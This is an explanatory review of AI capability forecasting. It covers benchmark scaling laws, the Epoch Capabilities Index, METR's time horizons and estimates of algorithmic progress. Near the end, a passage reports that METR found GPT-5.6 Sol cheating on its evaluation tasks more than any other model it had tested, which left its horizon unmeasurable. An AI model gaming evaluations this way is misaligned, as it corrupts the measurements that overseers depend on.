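Researchers at Apple took the direct route in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and evaluated them on 12 benchmarks. In the basic version of their law, the number of training tokens per parameter stays at 20 and accuracy depends on compute alone:

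−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. Halving −log Q is the same as taking the square root of Q, so a Q of 25% would rise to 50%, then 71%, 84% and 92%. The gains shrink as Q approaches 100%, even though each tenfold increase still halves −log Q.

The researchers fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, which lets the trend bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the results don't show which is right.

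The Apple researchers also compared their direct law with two-step fits on their own data. The direct law's forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average, and those of the two-step versions by 4.4 and 4.7. On ARC-Challenge, one two-step curve fit the small models better than the flexible direct formula but gave a worse forecast. Bhagia and colleagues had concluded that two steps work better, at least for the tasks they cared about most.

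The difference probably comes partly from how each team varied its models. A single compute figure fully describes a model only if the ratio of training text to parameters is fixed, as it was in Apple's comparison. The two models that Bhagia and colleagues forecast had trained on about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, far more than any model in their ladder, and a formula with separate terms for parameters and text can account for that. Apple's researchers also needed such a formula when they let the ratio vary, and it forecast their held-out runs with an average error of 1.8 points.

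Apple's team also showed how much these laws depend on the training data. When they repeated the experiments with ordinary web text alone, scores on eight general tasks still rose smoothly with compute, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

### Fits across many developers' models

Forecasters outside the AI companies can't use a company's private recipe to train a series of models of increasing size, so they have to pool published results from models that different teams built in different ways. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Because the models had different ratios of training text to parameters, the researchers used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then calculated how much compute a model with the ideal ratio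 would need to reach the same loss. They then fitted a sigmoid curve to predict benchmark scores from this adjusted compute.

The backtest held out the best models and predicted their scores from the rest. When the forecast spanned one order of magnitude in compute, the mean error was 6 percentage points on aggregate scores from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. Errors were larger over wider spans of compute, and forecasts made before a score had begun to climb were poor. Results on single tasks varied much more. More than half had errors below 10%, but a minority had far larger ones, especially tasks scored by multiple choice. Even so, the fits beat a simple forecast that used each task's average score.

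Whether 6 points is a small error depends on how fast the score is rising. In the middle of the invented benchmark curve given earlier, ten times the compute adds 16 points, so an error of 6 is more than a third of the gain. Near the ceiling, the same error would be larger than the gain.

A modest error in a predicted score can also mean a large error in the predicted date. Epoch's fit put human-level performance on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a probability of about 90% that models would reach it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about eight times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, an eightfold increase takes a year and a half.

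Ruan and colleagues dealt with the differences between developers more explicitly. Their models came from 21 families, and their general capability measure, S, takes the place of loss in a two-step fit. If C is compute and f stands for the family,

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

logit(score) = β × S + α

The logit function turns an S-curve of scores between 0 and 1 into a straight line. θ and ν are specific to each model family, while β and α are the same for all families on a given task. S can have several components, but three accounted for about 97% of the variation across the benchmarks, and the first alone for nearly 80%.

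With this method, Ruan and colleagues could forecast some abilities that seem to appear suddenly, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also forecast GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model acts over several steps, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This second forecast used GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, because OpenAI had not published the model's training compute. It is therefore evidence that scores on different tests rise together. Forecasting a new model family's scores from compute alone would first require enough models from that family to estimate θ and ν.

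### The upper edge and the task that kept moving

A company planning a training run cares more about what a well-made model can achieve than about the average model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high well-made models score for a given amount of pre-training compute. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and roughly 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, covering 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute so that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below it.

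The single best score can be an outlier, so the fitted upper edge of scores does not rely on it. A one-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. At 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the fitted edge was 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hard mathematics problems and 42% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

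Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the edge held for later models. They fitted it to the models from one period and measured the share of models from the next three months that fell below it. They did this for three pairs of periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, that share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

The 2-point error is in the share of models below the line, not in their scores. Even a line drawn far too high would be off by only 2 points, because at most 100% of models can lie below it. A second measure also accounts for how far each model lies from the line. On that measure, the sigmoid's penalty on newer models was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

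The comparison covered only amounts of compute present in both periods, so it tested whether the relation would hold for another quarter, but not for larger models. A longer check by Zhang and colleagues was also encouraging. They evaluated models released as late as March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed, and the old edges still lay above the best scores on most tasks.

The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Newer models, mostly those trained with a lot of compute, kept scoring above its estimated edge. In a separate fit by model size, the edge for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH Level 5 does, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this improvement came from compute, because later models of the same size could train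 on more text. But a forecaster who fitted mathematics scores to compute in 2024 and assumed that the curve would not shift would have predicted too little progress.

These results also qualify Hooker's finding that small models increasingly beat large ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated her analysis on the newer version of the leaderboard and found that the pattern was strong on mathematics but much weaker on MMLU-Pro. Hooker had used the older version, where many tests were close to saturation and larger models had little room to score higher.

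### Tasks that don't follow the curve

The most direct challenge to score forecasts is that lower loss doesn't reliably lead to higher scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

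Lourie and colleagues used a strict standard, counting a task as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss turned its trend into a straight line. They classed S-shaped rises as sudden jumps because such curves are difficult to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues' method fits S-shaped curves, so the predictable share might be higher than 39% by their standard.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small choices can change the result. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of questions about a conversation. The collection that appeared better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. Of ten tasks that two research teams had both used, three showed different trends in the two setups. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. The teams had formatted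 the test differently, with fewer answer options in one version.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that extra compute can raise the probability a model gives to wrong answer options along with that of the right one, so a forecast of accuracy has to predict both. Partial credit doesn't solve this problem. They tried the Brier score, which rewards a model for putting more probability on the right option, and it correlated with compute no better than the option probabilities did. They suggest fitting scaling laws to the wrong options too.

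Another approach is to model every question separately. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrowed a method from human testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × (ability − difficulty)))

ability = a × log(FLOP) + b

Here d measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The benchmark score is the average over all the questions. A model's chance of answering a single question correctly can go from near zero to near certainty over a narrow range of compute. The benchmark score can rise more gradually, partly because the questions vary widely in difficulty.

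Truong and colleagues tested whether results from smaller models could show which mixture of training data would score higher at a billion parameters. They used 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures. With only 50 questions per benchmark, their method matched the best conventional fit on three benchmarks and beat all the alternatives on four. It could also estimate a model's ability from easy questions and use that to predict its results on hard ones. But the test measured how well the method ranked mixtures, which gives little indication of how many points a forecast would miss by. The method also needs earlier models' answers to estimate how difficult each question is, so it can't forecast scores on a brand-new benchmark.

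On the remaining three benchmarks, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too similar in difficulty to separate the models. For BoolQ, Lourie and colleagues suggest instead that the models were too similar to reveal a trend. They also saw no trend in models from the same collection, but found one in other models that covered a wider range of loss.

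### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from predicting different targets. Gadre and colleagues, whose data supplied the 39%, had already reported that scores on single tasks were hard to predict, while averages over dozens of tasks followed clearer trends. Lourie and colleagues examined single tasks. Both findings can hold for the same models, because errors on different tasks partly cancel in an average.

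Bhagia and colleagues' results allow a rough check of that effect. For their larger target model, the eight forecasts average 66.4% and the actual scores average 69.1%. The error in the average is 2.8 points, compared with 4.2 for a typical single task. The two ARC forecasts were both too low, which made the error in the average larger, and averaging over more tasks doesn't cancel errors that share a cause.

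Random variation from a limited number of questions explains only part of the error in predicting scores on single tasks. If a model would answer half of all such questions correctly, its score will typically differ from its true level by about 2.2 points on a test of 500 questions, the size of OpenBookQA, and by 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042. ARC-Easy has 2,376 questions, which implies typical noise of about one point at most, but the forecast was off by 10 points.

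Both the direct and the two-step methods can work well when a team keeps one training recipe and changes only the amount of compute, but the curve may shift when the data or the test format changes, as Lourie and colleagues found. *Small-Scale Experiments* likewise limits the link between loss and ability to a fixed set of training data.

Some tasks also become predictable only above a certain scale. Bhagia and colleagues had to drop WinoGrande because small models showed no steady improvement on it. The Apple researchers used larger models, fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and forecast WinoGrande scores to within 1.2 points.

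Researchers still disagree about whether a forecaster can know in advance which individual tasks will be predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* presents its low errors as evidence against earlier claims of unreliability, but it covers 12 popular benchmarks, one modern training recipe and a short extrapolation. Bhagia and colleagues also kept the recipe fixed and chose tasks with a visible trend, yet their predictions for two of the eight tasks were off by about 10 points. A good fit on small models makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule it out, and average scores are safer to predict than scores on single tasks.

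### The distance to today's frontier

Most of the controlled experiments used models that were small even by the standards of 2023, when GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the estimate Ord uses.

| Study | Largest models | Compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | far below |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | 17 billion parameters, about 4 × 10^22 FLOP | about 1/500 |
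| Schaeffer and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, up to about 10^23 FLOP | about 1/200 |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | about 1/50 |

Zhang and colleagues come closer to current practice because their open models include versions trained further after pre-training. The Apple researchers tested models straight after pre-training and warn that later training can change the scores.

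If training compute grows fourfold a year, it will double in six months and increase eightfold in eighteen. Both increases are within the single order of magnitude that Epoch AI tested and close to the range of Apple's experiments. A forecast over this period also depends on a stable training recipe, and that condition is harder to meet because developers will change their data and methods in the meantime.

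Zhang and colleagues repeated their fits on public results for closed frontier models with known or estimated compute. Scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA, but on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition, models with more pre-training compute did no better than models with less.

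## What the capability scales measure

Because individual benchmarks can follow compute so differently, forecasters often combine many of them into one number for each model. The method of combining them also determines how much progress each step on the scale represents, and so whether a chart of progress looks straight or bent. The two most common scales, the ECI and METR's time horizon, both use an S-shaped curve but differ in how they estimate the difficulty of a test.

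### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI applies item response theory, the method that Truong and colleagues used for single questions, to whole benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles.

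| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising C from 145 to 150 increases α × (C − D) on ARC-AGI by 5 × 0.21, or 1.05. This multiplies the odds of success by e^1.05, or about 2.9, and raises the expected score from 48% to 72%. On WeirdML, the same increase in C multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the expected score by 10 percentage points.

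Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. This depends on different models having taken the same tests, and the overlap is limited. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

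The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty makes no difference to the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' original units, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. It makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one can compare the gap between them with the gap between two other models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* goes further and describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it.

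### The time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The current procedure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It averages their successful times, and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks for tasks without reliable data.
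2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

This is the ECI's formula with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. METR bases the difficulty on how long people take to do the task, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

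Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. The odds of success are then h/t, so the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is half an hour.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

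METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human completion times are for people who know little about the project. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR rated its longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16, with an average of 3.2 and no task above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

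Forecasters usually plot the time horizon on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling adds the same height. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it gave a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. Steady progress on the ECI can therefore look like rapid acceleration when the horizon is plotted in hours on a linear axis.

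### Equal steps are a modelling choice

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither picture is right. To say that progress has sped up, one needs a scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale. The distances between models on the ECI are determined by the logistic curve, which Epoch AI uses by convention.

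To see how much the choice of scale can matter, suppose the best model on a benchmark scores 50% in one year and 73%, 88% and 95% in the next three.

| Year | Score | Odds of success | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 95% | 20.1 | 3 |

Progress slows when measured by score, with yearly gains shrinking from 23 points to 15 and then 7, but accelerates when measured by the odds, with gains growing from 1.7 to 4.7 and then 12.7. The logarithm of the odds, which the logistic curve uses, rises by the same amount each year. All three columns rank the models in the same order.

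METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than the entire rise from zero to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it absurd that one version update could outweigh the whole earlier history of AI. On a logarithmic axis, the same increase is 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to 293 takes more than eight. Lewis notes that estimates this high are very uncertain and that the increase looks smaller on the 80% horizon.

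Lewis also suggests why the logarithm may be closer to what people mean by ability. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so doubling a task's length may add a fairly constant amount of difficulty. A more able person also finishes in a fraction of the time. METR's engineers were about 10 times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people.

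He considers the shape of the ECI's curve a fairly minor problem, since other reasonable shapes would change some gaps but not the broad picture. His main objection is that answering benchmark questions is related to, but not the same as, the abilities people care about. The last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter most for an autopilot, while even occasional success could be transformative in scientific discovery. The same gain in test performance could therefore be worth very different amounts in the two cases, and a better curve for combining test scores wouldn't fix that.

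### A bend that both scales could share

Both scales show faster progress from about 2024, which looks like independent confirmation. Lewis suggests that a common flaw may have produced both bends.

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of that year have slopes that average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. If the mix of benchmarks shifted towards the strengths of reasoning models, these models' ECI scores would rise faster than their general ability.

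METR's task collection also joins two kinds of task. The shortest are single actions that take people seconds, and the longer ones string many actions together. If a task takes ten actions, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore seem to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the long ones, and Lewis finds that the bend comes at about that point. Fitting one curve to both kinds of task also means that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by about 25% if the data are edited so that it passes every short task it failed, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

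Lewis calls his evidence on the ECI far from conclusive. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks won't necessarily distort it if all of them follow the same basic curve. The slopes of older benchmarks may also look shallow because most of the tested models are far above those benchmarks' difficulty. He didn't recalculate the index separately for older and newer benchmarks, which would have been a more direct test.

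Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found no speed-up on an index built from WeirdML alone. That fits Lewis's account, because WeirdML's slope is shallow and its tests didn't change. But WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The index would also show no speed-up if progress had accelerated only in the skills that developers trained.

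Changing the tasks alone can move the trend. When METR (2026) switched to a larger collection of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. The bend in 2024 may still be real, but two scales with related weaknesses support it less strongly than two independent ones would.

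### Prediction without natural units

A forecaster can accept much of this objection and still use the scales, because even a scale without natural units is useful if it predicts results that weren't used to build it. Ho and colleagues tested this by dividing their benchmark scores into ten parts and predicting each part from a fit to the other nine. The logistic curve accounted for 86% of the variation in the withheld scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did slightly better, at 87%. The two curves space the models differently, so good predictions don't show that either spacing is correct.

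Ho and colleagues then used capability scores to predict METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, and it accounted for 85% of the variation among the rest. GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA's science questions, alone accounted for 75%. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Some benchmarks predicted the horizons better than the index did, but they shared at most 13 models with METR's data, and high correlations can easily arise by chance in samples that small.

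The measured trend also doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with random benchmarks left out, the yearly gain stayed within about 22% of the original estimate in 95 of the fits. This is weaker evidence against Lewis's explanation, because leaving out benchmarks at random doesn't remove the overall shift towards reasoning benchmarks.

A single number also misses differences between developers. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than expected from their capability scores, while several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Earlier coding scores are therefore useful alongside the ECI for forecasting later ones.

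Most of these tests fill gaps among models from the same few years. A forecast also has to extend the trend, and the choice of scale matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. If the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 repeats, the next horizon is 19 hours if the increase is a fixed number of minutes and 29 hours if it is a fixed factor. After three such steps, the forecasts are 33 and 177 hours.

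METR fitted several curves to data from models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that exponential growth, a straight line on the logarithmic axis, matched the data much better than linear growth. That is a practical reason to extrapolate in doublings, whether or not each doubling represents the same gain in ability.

### Where METR's scale runs out

METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needs much longer ones.

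The earlier formula shows why. With β at 1, models with horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours would complete 67%, 80% and 89% of eight-hour tasks. If METR had 20 such tasks, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about nine points, as much as the difference between the rates of the 32-hour and 64-hour models.

Cheating makes the measurement harder still. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to review and approve the post before publication. R&D World lists the three estimates that resulted:

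| Treatment of runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs removes data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. The highest of the three resulting estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. By Epoch AI's rule, that is about 23 ECI points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.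 Longer tasks would let METR measure more capable models, but it would still have to decide how to score the cheating.

As of August 2026, the latest horizon on METR's public tracker was the one added on 8 May for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR posted the 16-hour warning in the same update. The tracker had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The ECI has no maximum, but it also needs tests that the best models haven't mastered. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and similar limits. It can extend the scale with harder benchmarks, which is easier than timing people on tasks that take weeks. But according to Ho and colleagues, the fit tends to overestimate a new benchmark's difficulty when few models have done well on it. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in,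 so a model's ECI can change even when its own test scores haven't.

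## How much of the gain comes from compute and how much from better methods

Ho and colleagues' figures imply that extra compute and better methods have each contributed about half of the yearly gain in frontier models' performance. Other reasonable versions of the calculation put the share from methods between about a third and two-thirds.

### Dividing the yearly gain

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. The four models in each generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units on their original scale for each one-unit increase in ln(compute). One unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points, so ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points if methods stay the same.

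Ho and colleagues then subtracted the effect of compute from each frontier model's capability. The remainder, b in the earlier equation, grew by 0.297 units a year, or about 7 ECI points. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the equation for the yearly pace gives

0.168 × ln 5 + 0.297 ≈ 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.57 units a year

The frontier actually rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

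The match is close, but it says little about how much compute contributes. Because b is a remainder, a lower value of k leaves more for methods, and the two parts still add up to roughly the observed total. Repeating the sum with the other values that Ho and colleagues report makes this plain:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain from fivefold compute | Gain from methods | Sum | Methods' share |
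|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama generation | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 67% |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 52% |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 37% |

Every sum falls inside the confidence interval. The check does support the assumed growth in compute, since the average figures would match exactly if compute had grown about 4.5-fold a year.

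The last row probably overstates the contribution of compute, because it comes from a single line fitted through models with different recipes. Ho and colleagues are also suspicious of the low value for Llama 3.1, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. None of the three generations includes a reasoning model, so applying their k to today's frontier models assumes that extra training compute helps reasoning models just as much.

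Ho and colleagues also tried an approach that does not use k. They grouped models with nearly the same training compute and measured how quickly the best capability in each group rose. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year, which would give methods an even larger share, but the rises ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 across groups, and the team considers this approach less reliable.

The shares in the table imply that if compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would still rise at 37% to 67% of its present pace. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold to 2.24-fold a year, the pace would fall by about a sixth to a third.

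### Why estimates range from 1.6 to 60 times a year

By Ho and colleagues' average figures, better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Their confidence intervals for the three Llama generations together span factors of 1 to 50 a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper Anson Ho also led, gave an older estimate of about threefold a year. That estimate covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, before the first reasoning models, whereas the newer one relies on benchmark scores, which also reflect some of the gains from later stages of training. The older paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls that assumption clearly false and acknowledges that the resulting error could be large in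 either direction.

The highest estimates measure how fast developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models released between 2023 and 2025. It takes a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks and tracks the models that reached each level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

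Estimates for single capability levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold per year, and some trend lines were based on only two or three models. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, because newer models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

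Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier partly because of distillation, in which a strong model helps to train a smaller one. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and if it were included, the first student would have saved no compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't produce capabilities that no model has yet reached.

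These rates are also hard to reconcile with the observed growth of the frontier. If methods improved 60-fold a year and compute grew fivefold, effective compute would grow 300-fold. With k at 0.168, capability would then rise by 0.96 units a year, well above the observed 0.55. Even the 16-fold rate would give 0.74. The 16-fold rate would fit with Llama 3.1's lower k, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the 60-fold rate than against the 16-fold rate.

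At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the gain from better methods at about 1.6-fold a year for models with a fixed size and a fixed amount of data. This excludes the savings from balancing the two better. In Epoch AI's review, Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

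To compare the estimates, suppose again that compute grows fivefold a year. If methods improve m-fold a year, their share of the growth in effective compute is ln m / (ln m + ln 5).

| Source | Yearly factor | What it covers | Implied share of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | fixed data and model size | 23% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 41% |
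| Ho and colleagues | 6 | frontier models on a capability index | 53% |
| Ho's guess in Epoch AI's review | 10 | all stages of training | 59% |
| MIRI | 16–60 | catching up with existing capabilities | not applicable |

The shares of the gain vary much less than the yearly growth factors, because capability depends on the logarithm of compute. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, their share rises by only 18 percentage points.

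"Algorithmic progress" may also be a misleading name for these gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, theirs would differ by a factor of about a million. Ho doubts that changes in architecture and training algorithms could explain so much. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the rest comes from better training data. Developers once relied on barely filtered web pages but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge admits that he is drawing on experience rather than detailed evidence. Ho finds the argument plausible but isn't sure that better data explains enough of the gain, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

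### Methods that work better at large scale

Dividing the gain between compute and methods is even harder if some methods help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods while trying to explain the older paper's estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

They began by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements tested included the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, the type that nearly all language models use today. Together, all the tested improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying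 the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for techniques the team had not tested, the total reduction stayed below a factor of 100.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's loss falls along a steeper power law, so its advantage grows with compute.

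Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They calculate that at that scale, early transformers were 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recommended balance of model size and training text to Hoffmann and colleagues' added another factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale added a factor of 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose benefit grows with compute, account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

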